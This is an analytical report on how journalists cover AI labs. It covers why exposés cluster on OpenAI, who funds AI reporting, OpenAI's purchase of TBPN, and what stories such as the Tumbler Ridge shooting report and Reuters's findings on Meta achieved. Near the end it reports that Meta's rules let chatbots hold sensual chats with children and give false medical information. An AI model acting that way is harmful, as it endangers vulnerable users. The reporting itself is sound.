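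The right measure to divide coverage by depends on why the coverage matters. For stories about chatbots that give dangerous advice, the natural choice is the number of users, because a fault in ChatGPT reaches more people than the same fault in Claude. Revenue is a better guide to a company's power over its customers and the wider economy. Most exposés about OpenAI cover subjects such as who controls the company and whether its safety staff can speak freely. Neither measure suits these subjects, which matter mainly because of how capable the company's models are. Judged by capability, the leading labs deserve roughly equal scrutiny, whatever their sales.

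### How to count exposés alone

A direct count of exposés would avoid most of these problems. A researcher would first choose the period and the outlets, including specialist sites and national newspapers. Two people would then read each article about a leading lab and independently decide whether it was an exposé. They would group articles about the same revelation, credit the outlet that published it first, and record which company it concerned and whether the evidence came from documents, named people or anonymous sources.

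A count of exposés could look very different from a count of articles. At least four other outlets rewrote the Wall Street Journal's story about the dismissed safety researchers, so that story would add at least five to OpenAI's count of articles but only one to its count of exposés. News of the Hugging Face break-in would not count as an exposé, however damaging, because OpenAI announced it. The readers would also need a rule for follow-up articles. Piper's second article on the exit agreements contained important new revelations, so it could reasonably count as a separate exposé.

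Finke and Casper have come closest to such a count. They had an AI model group stories about the same event and pick one from each group, and ended up with 206 negative stories. But they included complaints that aren't exposés, such as a blog post about a customer who waited more than a month for Anthropic to settle a billing problem. They also capped the automatically selected stories at 50 per company, which suited their experiment but hides how concentrated the stories are on OpenAI. Their search also missed some well-known controversies. Four experts in AI policy and journalism gave them 41 suggestions, of which 17 were relevant and not yet on the list.

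Databases of AI incidents are much larger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and used AI models to label each one. On a sample of 100, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's, so counting exposés this way on a large scale would be practical. The databases are a poor substitute for such a count because they record only harm that involves an AI system, which excludes OpenAI's exit agreements, Altman's dismissal and the unkept promise of computing power.

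The databases also reflect what the press prefers to cover. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that one of them relies on media reports, almost all of them in English, and that these favour surprising or controversial cases. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident is especially likely to enter a database if an American chatbot produces something shocking and the output goes viral. ChatGPT is the best-known American chatbot, so its failures are more likely to be included than similar failures in a hospital's scheduling software.

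### Readers, fame and conflict

Large companies generally get more press than small ones. *Media Coverage and the Cross-section of Stock Returns* (2009), by the economists Lily Fang and Joel Peress, found that an American company's size strongly predicted how much four national newspapers wrote about it. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue but still had less coverage, so revenue can't be the whole explanation.

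Editors probably care more about how many readers recognise a company. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and for many of them it was the first AI system they had knowingly used. Its release also led to more news about AI in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites and found that attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. OpenAI was an obvious subject for editors who suddenly needed AI stories.

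The fame of AI leaders adds to this concentration. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative economy, found Altman in 32 articles, more than any other public figure and ahead of Taylor Swift with 18. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared in four. Amodei was not among the 36 people who appeared in at least three. A leader can also get a much larger share of coverage than their company. In CARMA's 2026 count, Musk had 30% of leader coverage, while xAI had 6% of company coverage. The fame of both Altman and Musk draws coverage to OpenAI, which may help or harm the company.

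Conflict was probably the main reason coverage of Anthropic increased. The company presented itself as the cautious AI developer throughout 2025 and received 4% of company coverage. In February 2026 it ran Super Bowl advertisements that Altman called "deceptive", and was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Medianet reports that mentions of Claude in the Australian media had been flat until then. Sanchis also credits Anthropic's clashes with the US government for its rise.

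Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly in those months, and better products would have brought it some extra attention anyway. But a company's business usually grows more gradually than Anthropic's coverage did that February, which suggests that conflict was the main cause. Google searches for Claude rose at the same time, which Medianet takes as evidence that coverage wins customers. The rise could equally mean that readers wanted more news about Claude, or that people were searching for what they had just read.

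OpenAI has had more conflict to report on than any of its rivals. Its board dismissed its chief executive, one of its founders sued it, and a group of former staff left to start its closest competitor. Reporters can present each of these stories as a struggle between people readers already know. Barakat noticed that the New York Times tended to cast AI stories as contests between heroes and villains, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI as an example.

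Critics outside journalism also have reasons to choose a famous target. In *Shaming the Corporation* (2014), the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child found that activists in the American anti-sweatshop campaign of the 1990s were more likely to target large companies with well-known brands. Shoppers could not be expected to boycott a manufacturer they had never heard of, and well-known brands had reputations to lose. Campaigners on AI face a similar choice. A letter about OpenAI will attract more politicians and donors than a letter about a company most of them can't name, and each campaign gives reporters another reason to write about OpenAI. The comparison between campaigners and reporters has limits, because reporters want new stories, while campaigners may be content with familiar ones.

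### Sources, habits and costs

OpenAI's fame explains how often it is mentioned better than it explains the number of exposés, which depend on people willing to reveal what the company has not. OpenAI has an unusual number of such people, including most of the signatories of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn. Many other former employees became freer to talk that year, when OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism. Reporters also had Amodei's notes and the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

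OpenAI's disputes have left many people with a grievance, or at least a reason to correct someone else's account. Several of them are also wealthy or work for competitors, so they have less to fear from their old employer. The number of former staff alone does not explain the coverage. Google DeepMind is five years older than OpenAI and must also have many former employees, yet few of them have given reporters internal documents.

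Reporters' habits reinforce the concentration on OpenAI. A few journalists write much of the news about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 3,098 articles published over eleven years in four British and American outlets, more than 200 of which were by Cade Metz. A prolific reporter assigned to OpenAI learns who works for whom and whose word to trust. A source who has spoken to the reporter once may call again or recommend a colleague. This makes the next story about OpenAI easier to get than the first story about another lab, even if the other lab has more to hide.

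News outlets also follow each other. The Information advertises to subscribers that the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal have followed up its exclusives. The claim is promotional, but it matches what happened with several stories about OpenAI. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues gathered more than 13,000 public documents about AI companies' dealings with each other, and found that more than one document generally covered each event. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 of the 15,539 articles they first retrieved as complete or near-complete duplicates. Some appeared more than once only because the searches overlapped, but others were republished stories with minor changes such as a new headline.

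Finding a story costs a newsroom far more than following one that another outlet has broken. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford economist James Hamilton argued that newsrooms produce too little investigative reporting because they pay for all of it but receive only a small part of the benefit. He estimated that one newspaper's series on failures in North Carolina's probation system cost roughly $200,000 and was worth more than $60 million to society in its first year, mainly because the resulting reforms prevented murders. The reforms also made people who never bought the paper safer. Competitors can also summarise an exclusive within minutes of its publication.

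Hamilton's argument explains both why investigations are rare and why they cluster. Investigating a little-known lab may take as many months of interviews and as much legal advice as investigating OpenAI. If the OpenAI story attracts four times as many readers, it costs a quarter as much per reader. An editor with the money for one long AI investigation a year will usually choose OpenAI, even if investigating another lab would teach the public more. The Reuters Institute's lead researcher, J. Scott Brennen, noted in 2018 that newsrooms had been cutting specialist science and technology reporters, which leaves fewer people who could investigate other labs. Some publishers now get extra money from licensing deals with AI companies, but those are the businesses they need to investigate.

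OpenAI may also have given reporters more to expose. Its exit agreements, for example, contained a lifetime ban on criticism. A reporter who looked for something similar at Google or Anthropic and found nothing would have had no article to publish, so counts of coverage would miss that search. Existing evidence can't separate this explanation from the others, because more scandals at OpenAI and more reporters looking for them would both produce more exposés. A newsroom could learn more by giving reporters of similar experience the same time and budget to investigate each leading lab, then publishing how much each reporter found, including the searches that found nothing.

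## Who funds this reporting, and how do the companies answer it?

AI companies and some of their critics both pay for journalism about AI. OpenAI has licensing deals with many of the largest publishers and gives grants to local newsrooms. Philanthropists who worry about the dangers of AI pay the salaries of reporters at some of the same outlets. Time, the Guardian and The Verge have benefited from both OpenAI's money and the philanthropists'.

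### Licensing deals with OpenAI

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its journalism, for example to train models or answer questions in a chatbot. *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete* (Romero, 2025) lists twelve publishers that signed with OpenAI between July 2023 and April 2025. Half of them have published notable reporting on the company.

| Publisher | Deal | Notable reporting on OpenAI |
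|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | July 2023 | After: follow-up stories on the whistleblowers' complaint and the fired researchers |
| News Corp (Wall Street Journal) | May 2024 | After: the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and the fired researchers |
| Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | May 2024 | Before: the exit agreements. After: testimony at the Musk trial |
| The Atlantic | May 2024 | Before: Hao and Warzel on the board crisis |
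| Condé Nast (New Yorker, Wired) | August 2024 | Before: Duhigg on the board crisis. After: Farrow and Marantz on Altman |
| Washington Post | April 2025 | Before: staff complaints about Altman and the whistleblowers' letter |

The other six are Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider (December 2023), the Financial Times (April 2024), Time (June 2024), Hearst (October 2024), Axios (January 2025) and the Guardian (February 2025).

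Vox Media and OpenAI announced their deal on May 29, 2024, twelve days after Vox published Piper's first article on the exit agreements and a week after the second. Such contracts usually take longer than twelve days to negotiate, so the two companies were probably already talking while Piper was collecting documents. OpenAI went ahead with the deal despite the articles. Their publication is good evidence that the negotiations did not stop the exposé, but weaker evidence of how the newsroom would behave under pressure, because Piper and her editors may not have known about the talks.

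The Wall Street Journal is a better test because its exposés came after its owner, News Corp, signed a deal with OpenAI. The Journal reported in 2024 that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New Yorker's long investigation of Altman also appeared well after its owner, Condé Nast, signed a deal with OpenAI.

These cases show that a deal doesn't always prevent damaging stories, but a milder effect would be much harder to detect. An editor might drop a thin tip about OpenAI but spend a week pursuing a similar one about another company. A researcher could look for this by counting each publisher's exposés about OpenAI before and after its deal, then comparing the change with that at outlets that never signed. Romero asks whether the publishers on the list can be unbiased. The list shows that they have a conflict of interest, but it includes no example of a story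 that a deal softened.

Publishers also have reason to doubt that the money will last. *Journalism Zero* (2025), from Columbia University's Tow Center, draws on interviews with 34 people, mostly news executives, whose views of licensing deals ranged from "a really scary moment for journalism" to "it could be free money". Google and Facebook each promised $1 billion for news in 2020 and 2021, then cut back or withdrew within a few years. Publishers may therefore feel the most pressure when a deal is about to expire and they hope for another.

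### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, writes in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. He counts $25 million in cash to US newsrooms over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Anthropic had given nothing comparable. Much of OpenAI's money goes through two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. In September 2026 OpenAI promised Lenfest another $10 million for AI fellowships, half in cash and half in credits for its own products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

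Most of the recipients are local newsrooms that would be unlikely to investigate an AI lab anyway, but some cover the areas where AI companies are based. The Lenfest programme participants named in OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI to advance their vital missions* (2026) include the San Francisco Standard, in OpenAI's home city, and the Seattle Times, which covers the area around Microsoft's headquarters.

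Tofel trusts editors to resist pressure from funders because he has often seen them do it, but he warns that larger sums increase "the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He gives no example of a newsroom that has softened a story. He advises recipients to put comparable effort into holding AI companies to account, and to tell readers when the money originally came from one. Both intermediaries have been his consulting clients, which makes his warning more credible because it probably didn't help his business.

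### Publishers that sue

The New York Times has the opposite conflict, because it could win a large sum from a company that its reporters cover constantly. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles without permission. In its public rebuttal, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". The Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces Mother Jones and Reveal, is in the same position, having sued both companies in June 2024, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*.

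The lawsuit is a good reason to read the Times's articles about AI and copyright with extra care. It is a weaker reason to doubt the newspaper's reporting on OpenAI's management, because that reporting would do little to help a copyright claim. Sutskever's testimony also confirmed two things the Times had reported about the board crisis from unnamed sources. The Times also accepts some AI money. As Romero notes, it resisted OpenAI but signed an AI deal in May 2025. That deal was with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

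### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains journalists and pays them to work in outside newsrooms. Its fellows spend three months on a course and nine months at a host outlet, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. In a 2025 appeal on the fundraising site Manifund, the Tarbell Center put the stipend at up to $70,000. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and The Information have hosted fellows.

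Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Several of the donors are close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often see advanced AI as a grave danger. Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic, so a damaging story about OpenAI may help a company that Tarbell's largest donor favours.

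In October 2025 NBC News published a story about OpenAI's legal threats to nonprofits critical of it, including the Future of Life Institute. The same month, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff, made a similar complaint on X. He alleged that OpenAI had used its court battle with Musk as a pretext and had tried to undermine a California AI safety bill through intimidation, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

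*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had privately complained to NBC about the funding of a story's author, rather than the reporting. The author was a Tarbell fellow, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the story's subjects, helped fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

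OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, and NBC should have disclosed it from the start. But the connection is looser than it sounds, because the institute gave Tarbell the $150,000 in February 2025 for a separate programme of grants to established journalists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025). Money for one programme can free up money for another, so a conflict remains, but this is very different from the institute hiring a reporter to write about itself.

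The funding is also irrelevant to whether OpenAI made the threats. Crosson accused the company of trying to discredit the journalism "instead of addressing the factual findings of that reporting", and Tani's account doesn't mention OpenAI asking NBC to correct any factual error. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

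### Who decides what a newsroom covers?

Critics have a stronger argument about staffing. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs in October 2025. If a newsroom cuts its own reporters while a donor pays for another, the donor has changed what the newsroom can cover, even without editing any articles. Tarbell's influence also grew as it went from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025.

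The Examiner also reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. This is weak evidence of bias, because the newspaper gave no figures and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Several topics it considered suspicious, such as deepfakes and cheating, are ones most technology desks would cover anyway.

Tarbell replies that it has two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and another between itself and the newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the outlets' own editors direct the fellows, though none would say so on the record. Tani adds that fellows have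 criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic and written some positive stories about AI.

A firewall can stop a donor from ordering a story, but the donor can still influence which subjects have reporters. In its public appeal on Manifund, Tarbell blamed weak coverage partly on journalists' scepticism that AI could soon transform society or endanger it, and said it wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood those risks. The centre says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But someone convinced the dangers are serious may sincerely mistake an applicant's doubts for a lack of understanding.

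Better training may still produce better journalism. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund that the Tarbell reporters who had interviewed him had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer mistakes than most journalists. Hobbhahn was recommending a donation and shares many of Tarbell's concerns, but his claim that the reporters had read his papers is fairly objective.

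Transformer, an AI policy publication, is less separate from its funders, because Tarbell publishes it and Coefficient Giving provides most of its money. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* promises to disclose these relationships when Transformer writes about its funders. It also says that Transformer covers AI on the view that radically transformative systems may be near and could be dangerous. These disclosures let readers take its funding and point of view into account.

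Tarbell can now influence far more than the placement of junior reporters. In 2025 it planned to give $350,000 in reporting grants. In October 2026 it pledged to give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027, as first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). The first grants were $250,000 for the US broadcaster NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Casey Newton of Platformer and the technology journalist Kevin Roose make with NPR. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists investigations of leading AI companies and their lobbying among the priorities for further grants. The first two grants leave more than $9 million, enough for eighteen more at Tarbell's usual maximum of $500,000.

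Some funders have different priorities. The Pulitzer Center, which supports international reporting, gives its AI fellows up to $25,000 each to investigate the technology's present effects. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), the center criticises both technology companies' grants to the media and their "inevitability and extinction narratives". A newsroom with several funders who disagree is less likely to adopt the outlook of any one of them. But most newsrooms have few donors to choose from, and AI money is already widespread. When Tani asked a prominent media ethics expert about the Tarbell fellowships, the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

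### How the companies answer

Public rebuttals can help readers, as OpenAI's objections to the Q* story did in 2023. A complaint about who pays the reporter is less useful, because it gives readers a reason to be careful without identifying what might be wrong.

Companies can also refuse to talk to journalists they distrust. OpenAI refused to talk to Karen Hao for her book, but she had plenty of other sources. Losing access matters most to reporters who rely on executives for interviews and product news. Investigations rely more on people and documents that the company does not offer, though they may suffer without the company's side. OpenAI does talk to some critical outlets. Its head of safety systems spoke on the record to the Wall Street Journal about the cancelled model.

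Leak investigations, such as the one that led to the 2026 dismissals, are more dangerous to reporting because they can frighten sources, even when the company accuses no one of talking to the press. Legal threats can have a similar effect on outside critics, especially at a group like Encode, where responding to lawyers may take up much of the staff's time.

### The purchase of TBPN

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live talk show on which John Coogan and Jordi Hays discuss technology news and interview executives and founders for three hours every weekday. The show has about 70,000 viewers an episode. OpenAI paid in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to a Financial Times report cited in Futrelle's *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination*. That is at least four times the $25 million in cash that Tofel says OpenAI has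 given to American newsrooms.

In a message published by OpenAI (2026), Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, promised staff that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. Altman wrote on X, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

Other parts of the arrangement make that promise difficult to keep. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, the communications strategist who helped Altman win back his job in 2023, and Simo also wanted its team to help with OpenAI's marketing. Before the sale, the show had eleven employees, said it was profitable and had Google's Gemini division as a sponsor, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI is closing the show's advertising business, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*, so TBPN will depend on OpenAI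 for money. Hays welcomed the sale as "moving from commentary to real impact", an aim that is hard to reconcile with being an independent commentator.

Still, Futrelle describes TBPN's interviews as soft long before OpenAI bought it, so the purchase did not silence an investigative newsroom. The show gives OpenAI's leaders a comfortable place to make their case and may give them less reason to face tougher interviewers, although Altman answered questions from the editor of *Fortune* five months after the purchase. Owning an outlet doesn't guarantee an audience. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz started a technology publication called Future in 2021 and closed it within eighteen months.

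### Which pressures affect what reporters investigate?

Pressure on sources probably limits investigations the most. A newsroom that loses a grant can look for another, but only a few people have seen a given internal memo, and if they are all too frightened to talk, the newsroom can't replace them, however much money it has.

Funding for staff also affects what reporters investigate. It pays for investigations that newsrooms could not otherwise afford and directs them towards subjects that donors care about. Investigations of AI companies are expensive and rare, so the additional reporting is probably worth some bias in the choice of subjects, as long as outlets disclose the funding prominently and other funders support what Tarbell neglects. Licensing deals and company grants could discourage investigations. The Journal and the New Yorker have shown that well-resourced newsrooms can resist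 this pressure, so the risk is likely greater at small outlets with few other sources of income.

Rebuttals, complaints about funding and friendly talk shows mainly affect how people receive a published story, but they can eventually affect what reporters investigate too. Semafor ended its arrangement with a Tarbell fellow in 2025 after several weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work, and Tani advised other editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view. If enough editors follow that advice without finding the money to replace those reporters, OpenAI will face fewer investigations, even if nobody has shown that the fellows' stories were wrong.

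## What did the reporting change?

Reporting on AI labs has led companies to change contracts and internal rules, sometimes within days. It has had less effect on the law, and there is little sign that it has changed who runs the companies. Even the apparent successes need checking, because a company may change a rule after a damaging story for unrelated reasons.

Four questions help to judge a claimed effect. Did the change come after the story, or at least after the reporter's first questions to the company? Did the company or a lawmaker cite the story? Was the change already under way? Did it last? Companies and politicians supply many of the answers, but a company looks better if it was already fixing a problem when reporters found it, and a politician gets more attention by citing a story in the news. So dated documents are better evidence than their statements.

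The table applies these questions to six stories, two of which concern the safety of people outside the companies. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025) relayed Reuters's findings on what Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to say to children. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI staff had debated whether to alert the police about a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

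| Story | What followed | Did the company or lawmakers cite it? | Already under way? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism and its threat to vested equity | Yes, OpenAI announced the main change to Vox | OpenAI said so, but outsiders had seen no sign of it | Apparently |
| Reuters on Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Meta removed passages, and a Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry | Yes, both | No sign of it | Unclear |
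| The Wall Street Journal on Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | OpenAI promised new measures, and Canada proposed a law that covers chatbots | Yes, Canada's AI minister did | Partly | The promises are hard to check, and the bill has not passed |
| Fortune on the superalignment team's computing power, May 2024 | No known change | OpenAI did not respond | OpenAI had already dissolved the team | Nothing to last |
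| New Yorker on Altman, April 2026 | Altman stayed in charge | Altman disputed parts of it | A promised change to the board came earlier | Nothing to last |
| Wall Street Journal on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release | Yes | Yes, OpenAI had already decided | The story did not cause the decision |

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. Ten days later, the Journal reported that OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the posts did not show a credible and imminent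 risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for alerting police.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources to describe the debate, but OpenAI confirmed on the record that it had considered a referral. According to AP (2026), the company also said it had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, after learning of the attack, so investigators had information about the account before the story appeared. The Journal made it public, and within three days OpenAI had to explain itself to the Canadian government.

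On February 23, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa to explain when the company alerts the police (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). After the meeting the next day, Solomon said he was disappointed to have heard no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg, 2026, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to impose changes if OpenAI did not make them quickly.

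OpenAI replied on February 26 with a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. The letter described some measures OpenAI had already taken and others it was now promising (O'Leary, 2026). Altman agreed to further measures when he met Solomon on March 4, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). The table lists the measures in order.

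| Measure | When OpenAI adopted or promised it |
|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for alerting police, which no longer depend on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack | "Several months" before the letter, by OpenAI's account |
| Help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | Also before the letter |
| A system to detect banned users who open new accounts | Already in place, but it missed the attacker's second account |
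| Better detection of returning users, and regular checks of the thresholds for flagging violence | Promised on February 26 |
| A direct contact for Canadian police, and local helplines for users in distress | Promised on February 26 |
| A review of previously flagged cases under the new criteria | Agreed on March 4 |
| A report to the minister on the new detection systems | Agreed on March 4 |

The most important change, the new criteria, therefore seems to have come before the Journal's story, though the letter gives no exact date and this depends on OpenAI's word. To reassure the ministers, O'Leary added that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it found it today. But if OpenAI did relax its criteria months earlier, it might have referred the account before the attack had it then rechecked the accounts it had recently banned. OpenAI agreed to such a review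 only in March, so the review is perhaps the best example of a safety measure that the reporting helped to produce.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Local police already knew the attacker. The Journal reported that they had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Alerting the police more often would also produce many reports, most of them probably about harmless people. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month, so a rule that flagged one user in a million would send the police 900 names a week. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

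In late April, Altman wrote in a letter to the local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, survivors of the shooting were among 30 new plaintiffs who brought the number of claims against OpenAI to 37, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News, 2026). *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Eby blamed the company for walking away from mediation.

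OpenAI asked the Californian court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that courts in British Columbia were better placed to judge a case involving the province's police, schools and mental health services, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The province filed its own suit in California on September 21. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that management refused. No court has tested this allegation, which goes further than the Journal's report that some employees wanted a referral.

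Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had also refused to give the government the attacker's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The refusal is not surprising, since companies seldom hand evidence to an opponent before a court orders it, but the public again had to rely on a reporter. Three days after the province sued, Mark Follman of Mother Jones published the first description of what the attacker's two accounts contained. He said OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

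The day after Follman's article appeared, Sharma said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). She had been pressing Ottawa for tougher rules since the spring, and the province was already in court, so the article may not have prompted her request, though the timing suggests a connection.

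### What Canada's bill owes to the story

The effect on Canadian law is harder to judge, because the government had confirmed in January 2026 that it was preparing a law on online harms. An earlier bill had failed to pass before the 2025 election. When Solomon summoned OpenAI, he would not say whether the government planned to regulate chatbots (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (Ridder, 2026).

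The Journal's story may therefore have helped bring chatbots into a law that was coming anyway, but it was not the only influence. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief that Owen and Hayes addressed to two ministers, opens with both OpenAI's decision not to contact the police and the scandal over images produced by xAI's chatbot Grok. The killings would also have put pressure on the government even if nobody had learned about the account.

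The bill does not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, which is the rule most closely connected to what the Journal found. Sharma had asked Ottawa for this requirement and complained that the bill lacked it, according to Fraser Valley Today. Marc Miller, the culture minister, told her that the government wanted guidelines instead. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in early December and that members were due to consider amendments in the new year. Miller cited Tumbler Ridge in support of the bill, but as an example of what online hate can lead to.

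OpenAI's promises are difficult to check. In April Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to the company's protocols and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). In September Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) presented the province's lawsuit as showing that OpenAI never delivered its promised reforms, but a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations. A monthly count of the users OpenAI refers to the police over threats of violence would be better evidence. OpenAI already publishes some similar counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for data. A jump in police referrals in late 2025 would confirm that the criteria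 changed when O'Leary said they did.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters's report on Meta passes the test more clearly. On August 14, 2025, Reuters published findings from an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to give false medical information and to help users argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed passages after Reuters raised concerns, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

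Meta removed the passages from its rules in response to the reporter's questions, before the story was published. Counting only the changes made after publication would leave this one out.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the next morning, citing "new disturbing reporting" (Office of Senator Hawley, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). In an August 19 letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) cited a second Reuters story, published the same day as the first, about a retired man who died after a Meta chatbot invited him to meet. By the end of the month, after a letter from 44 state attorneys general, Meta had announced stricter training for chatbots that talk to teenagers (BABL AI, *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*). *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot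 Policies* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2025) shows that he extended his inquiry to other companies, including OpenAI, in September.

Earlier warnings had achieved much less. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action had issued an advisory about the dangers to children four months before the Reuters report, according to Common Dreams (2025). Meta's rules still contained the offending passages when Reuters asked about them. In a letter published by his office, Markey later argued that Meta changed the rules only because Reuters had exposed them.

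The document probably made the difference. A company can answer a general warning by saying that it takes safety seriously, but that answer is much less convincing when reporters have the page on which the company approved the behaviour. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in 2024, when Vox published company contracts with executives' signatures on them.

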